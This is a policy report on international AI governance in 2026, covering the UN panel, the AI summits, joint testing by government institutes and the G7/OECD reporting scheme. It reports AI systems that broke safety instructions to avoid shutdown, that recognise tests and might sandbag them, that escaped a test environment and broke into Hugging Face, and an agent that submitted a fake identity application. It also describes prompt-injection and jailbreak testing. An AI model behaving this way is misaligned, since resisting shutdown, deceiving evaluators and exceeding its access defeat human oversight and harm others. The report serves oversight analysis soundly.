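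The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. By comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports. That is far too slow for AI, but it gives outside experts time to review the drafts.

The United Nations panel divides its subject into seven domains:

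- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security, wider systems and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Its most important finding is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them. One study found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The practical effect is clearest in computer security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, it used advanced AI models to search its code and fixed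 423. Attackers can also use AI to find bugs before anyone fixes them.

The panel also looked at automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. In one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks lasting up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour ones. The panel treats these results as a minimum because models have since improved. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make systems harder to control.

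Methods of control have not kept up. Researchers cannot guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions, and in laboratory tests some systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and one that can also deceive might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities so that testers wrongly conclude it is safe. Having a person check an agent's work, at the end or at every step, does not necessarily help either. The panel would rather assign people to decisions that involve much uncertainty or ethical judgement, and to work that no automatic check can yet verify.

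Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better and perhaps act too late. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics, but found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. The break-in at Hugging Face, ten days after the report came out, was a good example of the problem.

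The panel is more open about the gaps in its report than the report's headlines suggest. AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, but the panel considers the size of that risk poorly understood. Economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output in one scenario of full automation.

### Why the panel recommends nothing

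The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked them why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute our ability to provide the scientific evidence", according to the United Nations transcript. Ressa thought the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribed nothing.

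The resolution bars the panel from prescribing policy, which is a sensible rule. The panel includes scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who would probably have found it much harder to agree on what governments should do than on what the research shows. A government that dislikes a recommendation can also use it as a reason to dismiss the evidence.

In practice the panel doesn't always stop short of what a reader could fairly take as advice. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

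### Doubts about its independence

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not check whether the panel was free of influence from industry or states. They do not oppose having a panel, as Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one. They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured it.

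Their most specific complaint is about funding and conflicts of interest. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from technology. It does not give the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests with the report. The report does say that members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. Under the resolution, members must also keep disclosing conflicts of interest throughout their terms. But the public cannot see those disclosures, so they do little for public trust and the complaint stands. The panel could address it without much difficulty. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable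 database, and the IPCC, which keeps them confidential, has a standing committee that reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter what the panel writes, as they can with the IPCC, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line. Governments do not seem to have had that power over this report, because the panel says it had full discretion over the content. That is an advantage over the IPCC, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the findings.

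More seriously, the panel mostly presents a single broad consensus, although it has a mandate to document where scientists disagree. Ressa described the report as "the minimum we all agree on", but its disclaimer says that no member is expected to endorse every point. Governments therefore can't tell a finding that all 40 members accept from one that a sizeable minority disputed. If the panel had published the procedures that Britain asked for, readers would at least know how it settles such disputes.

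Tucker and colleagues are also right that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models but then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel probably had little else to use, since it reviews existing research and has no right to test anything itself, but it could have marked which figures came from such sources. Their complaint that catastrophic risk crowds out everyday harms is less convincing, because five of the eight headings under which the panel sums up its evidence concern inequality, local conditions, disinformation or human rights.

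The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, goes further and calls the panel redundant because UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency already cover the subject. The panel's work does overlap with theirs, and with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the panel cites repeatedly and whose first-named author is Bengio. What the panel adds is mainly that governments with no part in those other efforts had a vote on who sits on it.

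### Geneva: capacity or safety first

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 sent delegations. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, a senior adviser from the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

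Before the meeting, the organisers spent six months consulting governments and others and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries obtain the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to use, adapt and regulate AI. The ranking combines all governments, but most UN members are developing countries, which had been asking for a fair part in AI governance since the negotiations on the panel. China also supports this priority, and in February its delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

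The most obvious reason poorer states rank the two this way is that they are missing out on AI's benefits. A quarter of the world's people are offline, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

For these countries, a lack of capacity is itself a safety problem. The panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and their safeguards may not recognise local forms of abuse, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. A developer in California has little commercial reason to look for such failures, and a health ministry with no technical staff can't look for them.

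Dependence on foreign suppliers is another worry. In June 2026 an American export-control order compelled Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days. A foreign government that had built a public service on either model would have lost that service without having any say. Open-weight models appeal to poorer countries partly because no supplier can withdraw them.

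Bargaining power probably matters as well. A state with no frontier developer can't offer to slow one down, and it can't check whether others have. If it spends its time in Geneva on limits for frontier models, it is asking two powerful countries for something with little to give in return. Rich countries find it much easier to grant training, equipment and money than to accept such limits.

The ranking could still work against the countries that favour it. The panel finds that they are especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI because they are less able to limit the damage, so they would suffer if nobody restrained the most dangerous models. The two aims sometimes overlap. A testing institute in a poorer country would serve both, for example, and the panel suggests national and regional ones. But money and diplomatic time are limited, and the Dialogue's results leaned towards capacity. The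 UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs found emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for governments to work together. None deals specifically with testing frontier models or loss of control, although safe and secure AI was one of the agenda's four themes.

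The submissions' effect on that result is also hard to trace. At a Geneva event the same week, small groups of participants concluded that international bodies had created places to exchange views but seldom showed how those views shaped decisions, the Global Network Initiative reports.

### What the two bodies can do next

The panel and the Dialogue share scientific evidence, but neither can make binding decisions. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* states that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards. The panel also cannot force companies to hand over information. When OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs in May 2026, the panel was preparing its report and had no right to be told about them. Its evidence is therefore weakest on what happens inside frontier AI companies. The exclusion of military AI leaves out another large part of the problem, because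 states have the strongest reasons to race in military uses.

The panel can do more for governments that lack their own experts, including many in rich countries. A single reliable account of the evidence saves each of them from having to produce its own. The panel can also respond to events between annual reports by issuing short briefs. The first topics it has proposed are the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. A brief on AI agents that escape from tests would also have been timely.

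The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will have a harder task than their predecessors in Geneva, who only had to summarise a discussion. The resolution requires the new co-chairs to consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas", which will not be binding but which governments will have to negotiate. The result goes to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

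After that, the future of both bodies is uncertain. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the panel has three years while the Dialogue has only one more session. The resolution does describe the Dialogue as annual, though it schedules only the 2026 and 2027 sessions. During the review, the Assembly can decide whether both bodies continue on their present terms. The panel's members serve until February 2029, so they could still be writing reports for the Dialogue after it has stopped meeting.

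The General Assembly's debate in September 2026 seems to have changed little, and the Dialogue still operates on its 2025 terms. The participants whom Tanner and colleagues heard in July had expected little to change unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. The steps that followed were procedural. The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting came out in September, and on 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair the New York session.

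Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's safety track and wanted more. Their article, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), set out four things the UN could do straight away. It could give the panel's evidence a formal channel into the negotiations before May. It could assemble a common baseline for safety from existing documents, such as the OECD's principles and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. It could set up a trust fund to pay for poorer participants, as the IPCC has. It could also support a few cross-border "sandboxes", in which regulators from several countries jointly supervise trials of new products.

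The request for a formal channel addresses a gap in the resolution. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, but the resolution directs the co-chairs to base the common understandings on earlier summaries and contributions from "other stakeholders", and does not mention the panel's findings. The trust fund would need donors, because the Assembly provided no new money. The baseline would be the most useful of the four if governments could agree on it, but a text assembled from existing commitments would add little to what companies and states have already promised.

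Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want developers to release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The UN cannot currently arrange this because it has no staff who test frontier models and no authority to delay a release.

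## The AI summits and the network of government testing institutes

Several national governments have institutes that test frontier models. The international summits that Britain began in 2023 helped connect these institutes, but the summits have since been mostly about other subjects.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 worried mainly about the most advanced AI models. Their declaration singled out misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks as dangers of these models. It also mentioned harms to privacy, fairness and human rights, which the UN and other bodies were already working on. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Bletchley meeting as a complement to that work. The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks.

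The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced more specific promises. Leaders signed a general declaration on cooperation. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to connect their AI safety institutes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies, including some from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made voluntary safety commitments. According to TVC News, governments and companies also agreed that the next summit, in Paris, would define levels of risk that call for an international response.

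France, which hosted that summit in February 2025, had other priorities. Banners in the main hall advertised "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* complains that the organisers sidelined the scientific report. Delegates considered three statements, on AI's effects on society, work and warfare. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that the United States and Britain signed none of them. Britain wanted a stronger text, saying the declaration lacked practical clarity on governance and did too little to address national security. The summit did not define the promised risk levels, and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity".

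The United States and China both signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, including every G7 member. Vikaspedia, an Indian information portal, lists 91 countries and organisations. Late signatures probably explain most of the difference.

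The New Delhi declaration calls for secure and trustworthy AI but contains no concrete commitments, and most of its seven headings concern skills, access, science and growth. The Paris statements had called on countries to enact particular policies and restrict autonomous weapons. The New Delhi declaration's limited demands probably made it easier for the United States to sign. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) interpreted the US signature as part of a wider move towards voluntary measures and faster innovation. Fortune (2026) reports that leading AI companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments in New Delhi.

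The shift from safety to adoption is partly explained by who attended. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that representatives of more than 100 countries came to New Delhi. Most of those countries build no frontier models, and governments in that position tend to put access first, as the consultations for the UN's Global Dialogue also suggested. But attendance can't fully explain the shift, since France had already changed the subject a year earlier.

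Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that. According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, promised in New Delhi that Geneva would focus on international law and commonly accepted rules. The official announcement six months later was milder. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity and responsible, safe use. The organisers have left the programme open enough to add common rules later.

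### What became of the companies' promises

In Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris programme had no session to check whether they had. The most useful published count is in the scientific report that the Bletchley governments commissioned, which found that 12 companies published or updated a framework during 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

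The count shows that frameworks have become normal among leading developers, but it isn't a rate of compliance with the Seoul commitments. It covers all of 2025, although the companies' deadline was in February. It omits any company that published a framework in 2024 and didn't change it afterwards, and it may include companies that made no commitment in Seoul. It also doesn't measure whether companies follow the frameworks they published.

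Because governments never agreed in Paris on what counts as too dangerous, each company could choose its own thresholds, which made the promise easier to keep. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements, but Bengio and colleagues found that most were still voluntary.

### Ten members and a new name

The agreement between governments has had more lasting results. The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent in Seoul but are not separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the signatories planned to develop good practice, share testing resources, exchange findings and work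 together on monitoring harms and incidents. But the network's published work since then has been almost entirely about how to test.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. The new name describes the network's work fairly well, since its members measure models and do not rule on whether they are safe. The change may also have made membership easier for an American administration that prefers to talk about innovation.

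China and India are the most important countries outside the network. Both nominated experts to advise on the scientific report, so neither refuses all cooperation of this kind. The network's members can download and test China's open-weight models, but they cannot expect to see an unreleased Chinese model, and Beijing has little reason to trust results that its own testers had no part in. India's absence is more of a practical inconvenience, because the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute to help.

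### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 in which each tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same published questions. One set was school maths problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the passage could not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The institutes knew these tests were probably too easy for a modern model, but they mainly wanted to see whether three teams would get the same result. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores.

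| Institute | Maths, first score | Maths, after joint checking | Reading score | Set-up of the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic instructions, four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

Singapore's low first score in maths came from differences in how the teams ran the test, not from the model's ability. When the teams compared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software picked out the final number in different ways. Once they fixed these differences, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

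The reading scores differed by more than nine points because the Americans had worked harder to get the model's best performance. That is the right way to find out what a model could do for a skilled user, but not to predict how it will serve an ordinary one. If governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80%, this model would have exceeded the limit in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones.

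In the second exercise, which the network presented at the Paris summit, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Farsi and Kiswahili. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

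Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two models in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* and found that, on average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Unexpectedly, the models protected privacy less well in English than in other languages.

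The automatic grader was less reliable than it looked, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, a model gave a warning and then the harmful information anyway, and the grader passed these answers because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model listed some legal considerations and explained what the test would need. The grader passed the answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

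Even the human reviewers had no universal standard to apply. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to be malicious no longer worked as tests.

Britain led a smaller part of the same exercise, which tested hacking ability. This time the members agreed on their instructions and software before they started. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved them from having to spend time reconciling their results afterwards, as they had after the pilot.

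In 2025 every member except the United States took part in a third exercise, on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which had two parts. Singapore led one, in which two models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was ambiguous, and the safe response was usually to ask for clarification.

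One model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. In the language exercise, the best results for ordinary conversation had reached about 99%. The difference probably reflects a real problem with agents, but the pass rate exaggerates it because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools needed for an ambiguous one. The two automatic graders' verdicts differed from people's on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and were usually more lenient. A few agents realised that they were in a simulation. One of them made up an identity and submitted an application for a US Social Security number, then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly.

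Britain led the other part, in which British, Australian and EU testers gave two open-weight models a total of 119 hacking challenges and varied the settings. Most of the changes had little effect. Doubling the text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, though Seah and colleagues and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* differ on which model it was.

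Repetition mattered more. On the easier set of 79 challenges, one model solved 57% of them in some but not all of its ten attempts, and the other model did so for 49%. A tester who tried each challenge once could therefore easily have concluded that a model lacked an ability it had. Faults in the test computers may also have caused testers to underestimate the models, since the agents ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

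### What the members gain from testing together

The most obvious gain is that institutes find one another's mistakes. Working alone, Singapore would have reported a maths score more than six points too low and had no reason to doubt it. Native speakers caught grading errors that an English-speaking team would have missed. Agreeing on common software also makes later tests quicker, a modest benefit that every member can use.

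The exercises were rehearsals, and no government learned from them whether a new model was dangerous. The network warned readers not to treat the 2025 results as evidence that a model was unsafe or ready for release.

The gains were also uneven. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises, which were still the only published ones in November 2026. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too. Kenya went from checking answers in the language exercise to writing new fraud and phishing tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran those tasks and chose how to score them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is rich, so money can't be the only explanation, and both countries may have been content with the division of work. Still, Kenya has taken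 part in two international tests without showing that it could repeat either alone. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

The network published a guide for independent evaluators in July 2026, based on some of its experience. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises them to decide exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test, to record every change of settings and to compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample of answers. The pilot shows why evaluators need this advice. But the guide covers only tests that a computer can grade, and mostly those that measure ability. It leaves out deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most issues specific to agents. An evaluator would need all of these to prevent another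 break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The scientific report and its missing backer

The scientific report has broader support than the network. Twenty-nine countries, including China and India, each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but not this one. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026) reports that the United States had commented on drafts and that its reason for not signing is unclear.

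The American refusal probably changed little in the report's text. The advisers gave only technical feedback, the writers had full control of the content, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed it. But the report lost its value as a shared starting point for diplomacy, because a Chinese or European negotiator can't present its findings to American officials as something the US government has already accepted.

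Bengio and colleagues share the UN panel's worry that governments may have to act before they have good evidence. They add that testing models before release has become harder since their report's first edition, because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. In a small example of this, agents in Singapore's test recognised that they were in a simulation.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Evidence from actual use also has gaps. Researchers have documented many cases of fraud and blackmail with AI-generated material, but they have little systematic data on how common or serious these crimes are.

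### Early access in the United States

Governments can fill some of these gaps only if they get access to models before their public release. The US government has two arrangements for early access, which may or may not be connected.

The older one is CAISI's set of voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and three more developers followed in May 2026. The tests focus on national security, especially hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration began this work, and the Trump administration has extended it while ending other AI rules.

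The newer arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump called off the first signing ceremony because the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reports, and the final version cut the period to 30 days. Under the procedure described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to qualify. Their developers may then give the government access before they release the model to "other trusted partners". These can include operators of critical infrastructure, who would have time to fix weaknesses that the model could help an attacker find.

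Access is formally voluntary, but TechTarget (2026) doubts whether it will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to the government or hope to.

Oddly, the order does not direct anyone to test the models. Tanner and colleagues note that its only stated purpose for the 30 days is to establish whether a model qualifies. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, only a consultative role. In August it was still unclear whether the two arrangements would be joined or run side by side. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the order may build on CAISI's testing because so much of the government's expertise is at CAISI. That would be sensible, since intelligence officials who had a model for a month without using CAISI's testers would waste much of the opportunity.

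### National access and joint testing

National access and joint testing could support each other. In the pilot, three capable teams met weekly over two months and still had to track down why their scores on school maths differed. A government that has a model for 30 days doesn't have time for that. If it uses methods the network has already agreed on, it can start at once, and its partners will know how to interpret the results. Joint testing already benefits from national work. The United States stayed out of the agent exercise, but the other members ran one of the exercise's two sets of hacking challenges with code that CAISI had written.

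For unreleased models, however, national access currently substitutes for international testing. The American order uses a classified process to decide which models qualify, and this will make it harder for the government to share what it has learned, even with an ally. Other countries are making their own deals. In June 2026, South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, according to New Kerala's *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (2026). A government with its own arrangement with a developer has less reason to press for a shared one, and a country with little to offer a developer may get neither.

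One government's test of an unreleased model could still help the others if they learned the result and had reason to trust it. The network most lacks a way to share results. Canada's institute has suggested disclosing a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as the questions about weapons or the tricks that defeated a safeguard. A partner could then judge whether the Americans had tested a model properly without learning anything it could misuse. This depends on Washington being willing to share that much, which the executive order does not settle.

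## The G7's voluntary safety reports by AI companies

A government that cannot test a model can still ask its developer what precautions it takes, and publish the answer. The G7 has tried this since 2025. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The scheme is part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which G7 leaders began at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That December, ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then wrote a questionnaire on how companies carry out the code and launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

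### The questionnaire and who fills it in

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: finding risks, managing them, public documentation, governance and incidents, labelling AI-made content, safety research, and benefits to society. Most questions were open-ended, and a company could answer at any length.

The OECD replaced its earlier reporting form with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026. Respondents now first say whether they build models, build applications or only use AI, and the form marks the questions relevant to each role. Many of the open questions are now tick-boxes. New questions include whether a company can interrupt an AI agent mid-task, whether it monitors how agents interact, when it considers a severe risk unreasonable, and who has the authority to release a model. The form also covers the two commitments that companies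 endorsed in New Delhi, to test models in neglected languages and to publish statistics about how people use AI.

Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI may file a report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China was in none of these groups when the scheme began, so Chinese developers could not file.

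The OECD does not check whether the companies' answers are true. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work. The company attests that the rest is accurate. The OECD can remove a company from its list for giving false information or acting against its own report, but since the OECD does not investigate, someone else would have to discover the violation.

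By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations.

| Country of filer | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark, Israel, Luxembourg | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Most of the growth in filings came from French organizations, probably because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and promoted the scheme. The added reports provide little information about frontier models. Only a handful of the filers build the most capable systems, and the others include the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years, and Google apparently did too.

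Meta, xAI and Mistral are eligible to file reports but have never done so. Mistral, however, was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged by late May to complete the new form, according to OECD (2026). The OECD asked for reports by 1 September, but fewer than half of those organisations had filed by the end of November. Amazon, which filed in October 2025, also pledged but had not yet filed again.

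### What a reader learns from OpenAI's answers

The first version included a question about when and how a company tests its models in secure environments. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company uses such environments for "certain types of testing", particularly with unreleased models and in exercises that need a controlled setting to avoid leaks. The company restricts access to authorised users, keeps audit logs and monitors the environments for security.

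The answer shows that OpenAI has such environments and which precautions it considers normal. A customer could reasonably ask a smaller supplier why it doesn't have the same. But OpenAI didn't say which tests take place outside these environments, whether a model inside one can reach the internet, who reads the logs, or how often something has gone wrong. Those facts mattered fifteen months later, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident doesn't prove the answer false, since OpenAI had claimed only that some tests were secure and was describing its practice in 2025. But the answer is of little use for judging the risk, because it is compatible with both good and bad containment.

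Version 2.0 only partly improves on this question. It lists measures for companies to tick, including isolated test environments and restrictions on outbound internet access, which will make companies' answers easier to compare. But the form covers only which measures a company uses, not whether they worked, so a company can honestly tick the box for a barrier that its models have already got through.

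OpenAI's answer about incidents has the same weakness. It describes investigation logs, root-cause reviews and several channels for telling customers, regulators and the public, but it names no incidents.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is even less informative on its own, because most of its answers only refer the reader to a section of the company's website. The *Voluntary Commitments* page, for example, does describe how outsiders can report a security flaw. But Anthropic can change that page at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company was promising in April 2025.

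### The quality of the filings

Bogen and colleagues found these problems throughout the first 24 filings, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen filings described company-wide practice, one focused on particular models, and ten covered both. Companies described programmes for attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others, despite having plenty of staff to write a full answer, and relied on links to documents they had already published.

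The OECD (2025) read nearly the same reports more favourably, and concluded that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The two readings are compatible because the OECD summarised what companies reported doing, while Bogen and colleagues asked whether anyone could confirm it.

The scheme may help companies more than it helps the readers of their reports. While filling in the form, a company can discover that nobody is responsible for a particular risk, or that two departments follow different rules. Bogen and colleagues count this among the main benefits, and it would explain why small firms with no frontier model file reports. The scheme is not well known outside the companies. Of 110 people in the AI field who answered a survey, about half had heard of it but did not know it in detail.

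Developers also score poorly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate them on what they reveal about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some of the criteria and made the test harder. Developers can score zero on a criterion if their disclosure is vague. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosure of how it acquires training data, although OpenAI had named its broad sources as public information, data from partners, and material from users and hired trainers.

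For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies, not only AI developers, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed in December 2025 and which often write about misalignment, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers as a whole. Still, the gap suggests that companies left to choose their own subjects prefer risks the public already knows about. Saeri and colleagues therefore want every company to report on a standard set of risks, plus others that suit its sector and role.

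### Two legal duties

Some disclosure is compulsory in the EU and California. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

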